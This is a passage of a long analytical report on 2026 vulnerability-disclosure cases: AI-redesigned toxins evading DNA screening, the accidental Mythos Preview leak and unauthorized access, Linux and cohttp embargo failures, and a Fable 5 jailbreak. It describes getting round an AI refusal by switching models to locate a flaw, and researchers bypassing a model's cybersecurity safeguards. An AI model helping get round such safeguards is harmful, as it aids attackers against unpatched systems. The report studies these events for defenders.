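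Nobody had a product launch that required announcing the flaw by a certain date. The screening companies could also prepare their changes in private, whereas the Linux developers who fixed Meltdown had to work in public.

Luck probably helped as well. The design tools were available to anyone, so an outside researcher could have run the same experiment and posted the results. The embargo lasted because nobody else made the discovery, or anyone who did kept it to themselves.

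### How much the update protects

The patched software still missed a small fraction of the variants, as WBHM reported. The team has since tested whether a buyer could evade the software by ordering a gene in pieces and assembling them later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut about 5,500 hazardous sequences, mostly redesigned ones, into roughly 700,000 fragments. The 2024 US framework called for screening software to recognise fragments of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and recommended that it handle fragments of 50 by October 2026. Two of the four tools handled 50-nucleotide fragments well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

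To compare the tools, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of mistake. If TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences a tool labels correctly, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of misses, the score is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect tool scores 1 and a tool that gets everything wrong scores −1. The score counts both missed toxins and false alarms, because a tool could catch every toxin by flagging every order, which would be useless to a company. At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, so a company's protection depends a good deal on which tool it uses.

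These results are encouraging but limited. The team used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when screening them whole in the earlier study, so the results provide little evidence about the variants that most of the tools had missed. Eight of the 13 authors also work for organisations that make or use screening software. That is hard to avoid when the makers have to supply the tools, but it makes independent checks more valuable.

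Laboratory work offers some separate reassurance. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested the redesign method on harmless proteins. According to Wittmann and colleagues' summary of the results, the tested design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade detection by patched screening software while keeping the protein working.

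Better design tools could change that. Current screening relies on resemblance to something already known, so it would miss a working toxin that resembled nothing in nature. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins as the easiest case. Such software is not yet ready for real orders. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also saw predicting future hazardous proteins as a significant challenge.

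The authors don't claim to have solved this. Wittmann wants screening to be one of several defences, and Diggans has proposed repeating the whole exercise every six months, because the design tools in the original study were two years old when the study was published.

### What the authors withheld

The first flaw took a week or two to fix, but Wittmann estimated that deciding what to publish took a year and a half or more. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some told Alexanian that the potential harm was so great that nobody should ever share such information, while others said that nobody could build defences without it.

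Cautious advisers had an advantage in this process. According to the National Academies, Diggans observed that the most risk-averse reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. He wanted agreed categories of hazardous information and a structured way to argue about them. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) offers draft guidelines for such decisions but has not been peer reviewed.

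Science, by contrast, rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team was trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The journal eventually accepted a compromise in which the paper gave more detail than the preprint and IBBIS controlled access to the rest. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

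Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material. One contains the redesigned protein sequences. A more sensitive tier also includes whether the screening software flagged each one, which would show an attacker which designs got through. The most sensitive tier contains the code that generates the designs.

Any researcher can apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they lack one. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include nondisclosure terms. IBBIS intends to approve most legitimate requests. It gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them respond. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer run it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment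 to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

### The case against the gatekeeper

One objection to the restrictions is that readers should be able to check a scientific paper without asking permission. The authors reply that qualified people can still check it, and that they withheld only what might make an attacker's work easier than the public tools already do. Comparing the withheld material with public tools is sensible, but it supports some of the restrictions better than others. A capable attacker or an honest researcher could rebuild the sequences or the code with open-source software. The record of which designs passed is much harder to reconstruct without access to the screening tools, so the case for withholding it is the strongest.

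The application process may also lack independence. Alexanian is technical lead at IBBIS and co-wrote the study, and Microsoft, which led the study, paid for the endowment. A researcher who suspects that the detection figures are too high must therefore apply to an organisation with a stake in the result. The expert committee and the written reasons for rejection help, but appeals go back to IBBIS. The nondisclosure terms could also stop an approved researcher from publishing the sequences that prove a mistake.

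Withholding data can also weaken a warning. In January 2025 Alexanian spoke to scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design. They found the preprint more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity because, even in its reduced form, it included data. She thought the earlier authors had often left data out for fear of helping an attacker.

The authors hope the next team can reuse their process and finish sooner. If studies were done every six months, as Diggans wants, and it again took 18 months to agree on what to publish, each study would be three rounds out of date when it was published.

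## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability finding made public by mistake

In early 2026, Anthropic believed that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, a dangerous capability that no patch could fix. It planned to give selected defenders access before other developers built something comparable. But a website setting accidentally made the news public in March, and outsiders reportedly gained unauthorized access to the model on its launch day in April.

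### The exposed files

Anthropic's content management system kept website material in a central store. Files there were public unless someone marked them private, and anyone who knew how to query the store could retrieve them without logging in. It held close to 3,000 unpublished files, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), one of Nolan's two Fortune reports of 26 March. Many were leftover images and logos, but they also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post announcing Mythos.

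Accounts differ slightly on who found the documents. Nolan (2026) wrote in her other report, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had located them independently. Quartz credits Nolan with the discovery and says the two researchers assessed the files at Fortune's request. Fortune told Anthropic that Thursday, and the company had closed the store to the public by the time the story appeared that night. This was a small coordinated disclosure, but it protected only the files, since Fortune published the news they contained. Fortune did not report how long the store had been open, so others may have read the draft earlier.

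In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of similar models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Fortune mentioned no specific unfixed flaw in its description of the draft.

Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early-access customers and called it a "step change", with advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. It blamed the exposure on a human configuration error and said the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made an unrelated mistake days later, publishing about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

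### What Anthropic had planned to say, and to whom

The draft outlined a plan to release the model to defenders first. Anthropic intended to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their own code, and to share what it learned about the model's risks. The file was laid out as a web page with a publication date, which suggests that Anthropic would have announced the capability even without the leak. The leak therefore changed when and in what form people learned of it.

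There is less evidence about what governments knew. Nolan's account of the draft mentions no plan to brief them first. At the April launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) referred to "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but gave no start date for them. Officials may well have known before 26 March, but neither Fortune's reports nor Anthropic's launch announcement establishes this.

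### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, twelve days after the leak, and named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so some defenders probably had it before the public heard of it.

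Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These claims came from the company that sells the model, but they had some outside support. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. On launch day, Willison (2026) endorsed the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

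On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. All of them had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even after the expansion, the programme had about 200 members.

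A week later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with guardrails against cybersecurity use, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reported. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a "Specialized Access" tier of a broader programme for vetted security professionals.

### Rules that kept findings in

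The partners' first confidentiality terms required them to keep findings inside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in a widely used product would presumably have had trouble warning a non-member rival that used it. Partners had asked for these agreements themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tech Brew. A company might reasonably want confidentiality before it lets other firms learn how many flaws its software has.

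Anthropic began telling partners about looser terms in mid-May. Partners could now say that they belonged to Glasswing and, at their discretion, share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic said the programme had matured. The company was also under pressure from lawmakers who worried that secrecy would hold back wider defence, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

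The original terms lasted about five weeks after the launch. Their restrictions may have delayed warnings to outsiders whose software had the same flaws, though no partner has publicly described such a case.

### 271 Firefox fixes and a growing backlog

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had one of the best results. It had earlier scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla post saying that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in version 150, released in the week of 21 April. That is about twelve times as many, though the scans may have differed in effort as well as in model. The fixes were ready when Mozilla announced the number, so the announcement gave attackers little more than the usual chance to study a patch.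 TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reported that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thought defenders could now win "decisively".

Another partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, the company and its partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws at those two levels.

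Mozilla and Cloudflare were fixing their own code, but Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, where volunteers usually make the repairs. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws and 62.4 per cent to be high or critical. If the rest were similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code.

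Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. On average, a serious bug took two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By 2 November the patched share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports will turn out to be false alarms, and Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. Even so, Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster but helped the volunteers who have to fix them far less.

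### The users in the chat group

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it launched. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity.

The members met on Discord, and one of them either worked for an Anthropic contractor or was a contractor himself. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used this person's credentials and information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune explained that the Mercor material described Anthropic's past practices, which helped them guess where the model was. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source said they could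 also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Fortune reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear when the access ended, what the users asked the model to do, or whether the claim about other models was true.

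How this group gained access matters more than what it did with the model. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but contractors who helped develop its models could also use Mythos, so more people could have leaked access than a count of Glasswing members suggests. A criminal with the same credentials might have spent two weeks using the model to look for flaws. Anthropic apparently learned of this group only from a journalist's enquiry or the published story.

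### News, access and the list of flaws

Anthropic had three things to protect: the news that this capability existed, access to the model, and the details of unfixed flaws. It could lose control of one without losing control of the others.

It lost the news on 26 March, and its own statement that night confirmed much of the draft. It could not take that back.

Anthropic very probably lost control of access on 7 April, though the public evidence is Bloomberg's reporting, which relies on documents and a single source. Anthropic has confirmed only that it was investigating. This loss was easier to limit because the users were reportedly working through a vendor's environment and had not copied the model. Anthropic could shut them out once it knew about them, but they would keep anything they had already learned.

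There is no comparable evidence that anyone obtained the list of unfixed flaws. Neither Fortune's reports on the exposed files nor the published accounts of the Discord group mention such a list. Six outside security firms and the maintainers of hundreds of projects each know part of it, so a partial leak could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings that lets outsiders count the flaws without learning where they are. Each entry begins as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the finding. Outsiders can't realistically work out the flaw from a well-made hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one recorded earlier. Anthropic withholds the name of the affected project until the disclosure period ends. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

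Keeping a list of vulnerabilities secure does not stop other people from finding them. VulnCheck identified 18 published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that an attacker could have found them too. Anyone with unauthorised access to Mythos could also have used it to find vulnerabilities, though the Discord users reportedly chose not to.

### Did the early news do harm?

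The leak may have done harm because attackers and rival developers could learn from Anthropic's draft that a model had pulled well ahead in cyber skills, which gave them a reason to look harder for ways to match it or break into it. Maintainers had patched very few of the flaws by then. Defenders outside the early-access group learned that a serious threat was coming but could not use the model to prepare for it, and Anthropic would not announce its organised programme until the official news twelve days later.

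However, much of this was already public. In February, OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic had acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in real software. A well-funded attacker did not need the draft to see where the technology was going. Twelve days was also very little time to train a rival model. The Discord group may have learned from the draft what to look for, but its reported route into Mythos depended on a contractor's credentials and the Mercor leak, not on the exposed files.

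The leak arguably helped because Anthropic had chosen so few organisations. All eleven named partners were based in the United States, and the later expansion shows that Anthropic thought the first group had left out important industries. Because of the leak, a hospital or a foreign water company outside the group learned of the danger twelve days sooner, and it could have started on basic security measures without access to Mythos. In May, Anthropic advised installing patches faster, requiring multi-factor authentication and keeping thorough logs, and noted that publicly available models could already find many flaws.

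How much difference this made depends on how many outsiders acted on a news story about an unreleased product, and nobody has published evidence on that. Twelve days is also less than the average time it took to patch one serious bug. The leak probably did little harm and a little good, mostly because it revealed the model's existence but none of the flaws the model had found. A leak of the unpatched findings would have been much worse, because attackers could have started working on thousands of them at once while maintainers were still asking for more time.

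## Linux and cohttp: embargoes overtaken by rediscovery and rumour

As far as anyone knows, Anthropic kept its list of unfixed flaws private, but three other flaws in open-source software became public in 2026 before most users could install a fix. Two were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each user and program may do. The third was in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml.

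| Flaw | How outsiders learned of it | What happened next | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Its finders published it on 29 April | Attackers were using it within days | Major distributions had none ready |
| Dirty Frag | Developers put a fix in public kernel code, dated 5 May | A stranger published an attack on 7 May | Kernel developers had fixed one of two flaws; no distribution was ready |
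| cohttp | Maintainers posted a fix for discussion in August | Probes arrived in about ten minutes | Not yet released |

There is no good evidence that anyone broke a promise in any of the three cases.

### Copy Fail and the distributors who had no fix

The Copy Fail vulnerability let an ordinary user take full control of a machine on nearly every Linux distribution since 2017. The Decoder reported that Xint Code, a team at the security company Theori, found it with an AI scan that took about an hour. Anand says a human researcher first had the idea of where to look. Within days of its publication, Iranian attackers were taking over servers and using them to flood other sites with traffic.

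Neither The Decoder nor iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Xint Code broke an embargo. Under the kernel's rules, distributors can easily learn of a flaw late even if nobody misbehaves. The kernel's security team only gets bugs fixed. Distributors coordinate on a separate private mailing list, linux-distros, and the finder is expected to write to it. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* strongly recommends that finders wait to do so until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The security team also signs no nondisclosure agreements. A finder could report a flaw, wait for the kernel's fix and then publish before the distributors knew about it, without breaking a promise. This may be what happened with Copy Fail, but The Decoder does not say whom Xint Code told beforehand.

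### Dirty Frag: an embargo on a fix that anyone could read

Dirty Frag combined two flaws from the same family as Copy Fail. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public Linux networking mailing list. A second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim, according to a timeline by the security company Reconix. On 4 May Chen publicly posted a different fix, and the kernel's developers eventually adopted that approach.

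Kim sent the full details to linux-distros on 7 May. According to his notes, quoted in the Linux.org forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, the embargo was to last five days, and it was agreed that he would publish if a third party released an attack first. An outsider published an attack on one of the flaws the same day, and Kim released everything after the distributors agreed. Microsoft confirmed real attacks within 24 hours. Until patches arrived, administrators could protect themselves only by switching off parts of the kernel, which also disabled IPsec (a way of encrypting network traffic) and AFS (a shared file system).

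The Decoder attributed the broken embargo to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. SiCk, who published the attack, gave a different explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026). He wrote that he had worked from the public fix after the Linux security developer Brad Spengler publicly compared it to Copy Fail. He had no contact with the embargo group and did not know about the 12 May date. He apologised to Kim, and told iTnews that he had used no AI and could not break an embargo he had never entered.

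This is SiCk's own account, but the main claim is easy to check because the fix was in a public code repository. James (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, accepted the account in the same mailing-list thread and thought the record needed correcting. SiCk spoke only for his own attack code, which he described as "at least one" of those in circulation, so he can't rule out a leak elsewhere, but on the available evidence nobody broke the embargo.

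A more basic weakness of the embargo was that Kim's patches had already been public for a week when he told the distributors, so the group could keep only the patches' importance secret. Kim had waited until a fix was merged, as the kernel's documentation advises, which meant distributors got no head start on outsiders who read code changes.

*Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes Kim's finding that the 5 May patch accidentally introduced another vulnerability, which stayed open for about nine days. The early publication cannot have caused this mistake, since the patch was already written. But anyone who wants maintainers to fix flaws faster should expect more mistakes like this.

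### cohttp: probes within ten minutes

The cohttp flaw could let a web request reach files outside the folder a server was supposed to share. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits Sapphire Livingstone with finding the flaw and helping to fix it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, wrote that he had received the report privately the week before and that Anthropic's Claude Fable had found the flaw.

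The maintainers then posted their fix publicly for discussion. Madhavapeddy said this discussion normally takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. About ten minutes after they posted the fix, his website began receiving requests that tested for this type of flaw, according to his note, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public repositories.

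He may be right, but the timing is weak evidence, because scanners constantly try this old kind of attack on public websites, whether or not anyone has just fixed something. To show that the fix attracted the probes, he would need to compare the number of probes with the number his site received on an ordinary day. Neither Willison's post nor *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a successful break-in.

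Madhavapeddy also tested whether a rumour would be enough to find the flaw. His own AI agents could locate it "just by knowing roughly what it was about", so he could have exploited it before the public patch existed. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese developer. One model's refusal gave little protection because another capable model would help.

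In this test, Madhavapeddy already knew the flaw was real and could recognise the right answer, whereas an attacker following a rumour might waste time on false leads. The quoted passages don't give a success rate or show whether the agents would have found the flaw without a hint. Even so, the result strengthens CERT/CC's old warning about naming a vulnerable component, because an attacker no longer needs much skill or patience to follow up the hint.

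Nobody broke an embargo here. The maintainers chose to discuss the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and strangers sent the probes.

### How often do other people find the same flaw?

People were rediscovering flaws long before AI models could help them. In 2019 Project Zero wrote that attackers were finding or acquiring many of the same flaws that defenders reported. It could not be sure this had happened with any particular report, but thought it happened often enough to justify a disclosure deadline.

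People who receive vulnerability reports think rediscovery has become more common. Willy Tarreau, who helps run the Linux kernel's security list, said the list received two or three reports a week about two years ago, perhaps ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. He also said, in remarks quoted by Willison in April, that two different people now reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before.

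Other projects have had similar experiences. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports in ten years, then more than 40 in a month. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, told the oss-security mailing list that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix, according to iTnews.

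The most striking example is Anand's online-store bug, which drew eleven reports in six weeks. Anand also quotes a post by someone who sorts incoming reports, describing waves of nearly identical reports within days of an AI-assisted discovery.

But none of this gives a general rate of rediscovery. Anand wrote about his bug because so many people had found it, and a flaw reported only once would be less likely to prompt a blog post. His bug was also easy to find and worth money to exploit, so it would attract more searchers than an obscure bug in a printer driver. Tarreau's daily duplicates don't give a rate either, unless we know how many of the other reports had no duplicate.

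To estimate the rediscovery rate, researchers could track a group of privately reported flaws from the day each was first reported. If other people reported five of 100 such flaws within 30 days, the measured rate would be 5 per cent over 30 days. The true rate would be higher, because some people who find a flaw don't report it. Security teams that handle thousands of reports already have the dates needed to calculate the measured rate. Until they publish those dates, it is reasonable to believe that rediscovery has become much more common in heavily searched software, but not to estimate how likely it is for an ordinary flaw.

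The evidence on turning patches into attacks also consists of individual cases. Anand's 30-minute attack on React could only make a test application stop responding, which is usually easier than taking control of it. SiCk, working without AI, had a working attack on Linux within two days of the date on the fix. James thought this showed how quickly people were now turning fixes into attacks.

In June the security company Calif warned that a patch for one product can reveal the same flaw in others. It had used public fixes in some web servers to find the flaw in Envoy, Pingora and Microsoft's IIS. *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Calif's explanation that "any capable AI model" could turn those fixes into an attack. Calif therefore notified the other maintainers and published its write-up, with protective advice, without waiting for all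 of them to release patches.

These cases show that a skilled person can sometimes build an attack in minutes or days. Failed attempts rarely get written up, so the cases can't be used to estimate how long it takes for the average patch. The fast cases still matter more to a maintainer than the average, since only one attacker has to succeed.

### The oss-security debate

oss-security is a public mailing list where open-source developers discuss flaws and announce fixes. On 28 April, the day before Xint Code published Copy Fail, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked whether embargoes still made sense for flaws that people find with AI. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, handles vulnerabilities for several large projects. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could trivially find any such flaw, and to stop handling them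 in secret.

Bachmeyer (2026) replied that projects should treat these flaws as already publicly known, because anyone who asks a similar question of a similar model should get a similar answer. He thought parallel discovery was the biggest risk. Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, supported him, observing that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo.

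Bachmeyer argued that a project can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet, a point he set out more fully in May. He did not claim that criminals already had every AI-found flaw. He reasoned that secrecy slows down the repair, so if it offers no reliable protection, the project should use the faster public route.

The three episodes only partly support him. Chen's report came nine hours after Kim's, which shows how quickly a second finder can appear. But both reports came within about a day of Copy Fail's publication, so news of that flaw may have sent both researchers looking for related ones. It is unclear from the published accounts whether either of them used AI. In the cohttp case, the AI-found flaw apparently stayed private for about a week, and the first known probes came after the maintainers posted the fix. Handling the flaw publicly from the first day would have given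 the same watchers more time to attack before a fix existed. There is no known sign that anyone else had found Copy Fail before Xint Code published it.

#### The cost of keeping secrets

Stanley's argument was more about workload. In a second message, he wrote that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but were receiving so many reports that handling them privately caused accidental breaches. Some fixes became public before distributors had enough warning. Developers were also using commercial AI services to write fixes for embargoed flaws, which meant sending the details to another company. If a report was public from the start, the wider community could help.

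Bachmeyer thought using a cloud AI service should count as breaking an embargo, though running a model on one's own computer would be fine. Stanley's colleagues were less worried because some business contracts promise that the provider won't train on a customer's data, and new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than the embargo. Stanley doubted both the promises and whether the delay would last. It would be safer to keep embargoed details off external services unless the maintainer has approved the provider, but many of Stanley's developers resisted working without AI.

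Dirty Frag supports Stanley's case for outside help, since the developers adopted Chen's publicly posted approach. But publicity doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Kim posted a patch for the AFS-related flaw on 29 April, and Help Net Security still listed the flaw as unpatched on 8 May. Stanley still accepted embargoes when necessary, and ended by saying he would keep reminding colleagues to use them only then.

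#### Cheap and expensive discoveries

Dahlman (2026) objected to treating all AI-found flaws alike. Almost anyone could find a flaw that a small free model can detect on a desktop computer, but one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing may stay secret longer. He also warned that abandoning embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without producing fixes faster. He argued that they should save emergency work for when there "is actually a fire".

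Tarreau (2026) disagreed about the value of expensive models, arguing that a determined researcher could find the same flaw by running a small model several times, though more slowly. He thought embargoes now worked against security because users stayed exposed while everyone waited. He had begun removing unnecessary details from the notes attached to each code change, then merging and releasing the fix.

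Dahlman's distinction is sensible while a flaw is completely secret, but the cohttp test shows how it can fail. A cheaper model, given a hint, may be able to find a flaw that took an expensive model to discover from scratch. Once a patch or rumour is out, the cost of the original discovery is a poor guide to how long the remaining secrecy will last. Tarreau's method has a related problem, since Spengler and SiCk recognised the importance of the Dirty Frag fix from public code. Leaving details out of the accompanying note helps only if neither readers nor their AI tools can understand the change itself.

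The strongest objection to public reports came in May from an account called ROI AI, which apparently sells an AI security product. It argued that private reports let volunteers work to their own schedule, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected he was arguing with a machine, but the objection is a good one either way. Announcing a flaw doesn't help a volunteer who can't fix it soon, unless the announcement brings in somebody who can.

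### The Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs

The kernel's developers took a position closer to Bachmeyer's. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, suggested a rule of treating any security bug found by AI as public, as quoted in Tarreau's *Documentation* thread (2026). Tarreau said this would help the security team a lot, though he had reservations. He and Kroah-Hartman settled the wording over the next three days, and the documentation's maintainer accepted it on 12 May.

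Torvalds defended the policy later that month. According to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he complained that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people kept sending in the same findings from the same tools. Developers were spending their time forwarding messages and explaining that someone had already fixed the bug.

Under the rule, which arrived with Linux 7.1, anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". The reason given in the Linux kernel documentation is that, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at around the same time, often on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug, say that they have it, and let maintainers ask for it privately.

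Other flaws can still go through private channels. Once a fix exists, the kernel team may delay its release for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large-scale rollouts. On the linux-distros list, the embargo period starts with the first message, even if there is no fix yet. This mismatch is one reason the kernel team tells finders to wait before contacting distributors.

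If the rule had applied to Copy Fail, distributors watching the public lists could have learned of the flaw as early as the kernel's own developers did. Attackers could have too, but they would at least have had to build an attack themselves. That might have been better for users than having a working attack appear before distributors had fixes, as happened.

The rule might not have changed anything for Dirty Frag. It covers only bugs found with AI assistance, and the published accounts don't say that Kim used AI. The embargo failed because distributors heard about the problem after the patches were public, and the May changes didn't alter that part of the procedure.

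The kernel's rule does not apply to cohttp, but the cohttp case shows the rule's main weakness. Madhavapeddy's agents found the flaw from a rough description, so an attacker might need only a public report, even one that leaves out the triggering code. Under the kernel's rule, that report would normally appear before a fix.

Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how often different people find the same bug. If several people find most AI-found kernel bugs on the same day, a private report protects almost nobody and a public one saves maintainers a lot of work. If that is true only of the easy bugs, the rule needlessly exposes the harder ones. An embargo on a PHP flaw later in 2026 lasted nearly two months before it failed, so at least some flaws can still be kept secret for a while. The kernel's security team is well placed to settle the question by counting the duplicate reports it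 receives.

In the meantime, projects can avoid publishing a fix before anyone is ready to install it. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes privately, releasing continuously, and filtering out known attacks before they reach an unpatched server. Private development would have helped with Dirty Frag and cohttp, since in each case the people repairing the flaw provided the first useful public clue. It would also add to the secret work that Stanley's volunteers are already struggling to keep up with.

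## The Fable 5 jailbreak: from a private report to a government order

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within two days of its release. Amazon told Anthropic privately, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US government. Before Anthropic had a fix, the government issued an order that led the company to take the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Here the finder deliberately told an authority that could act before the developer could fix the problem, unlike in the Linux and cohttp cases, where the flaws became public through code.

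### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic described the order the night it arrived, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later described the recovery in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Journalists have had to rely on unnamed sources to reconstruct most of what came before the order. The fullest reconstructions are *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

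| Date (US Eastern time) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find the jailbreak and notify Anthropic | Anthropic confirms the finding; Herrera and Nolan report the prompt notice without naming a source |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
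| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed source on Anthropic's side |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios and others |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
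| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new safeguard | Anthropic |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

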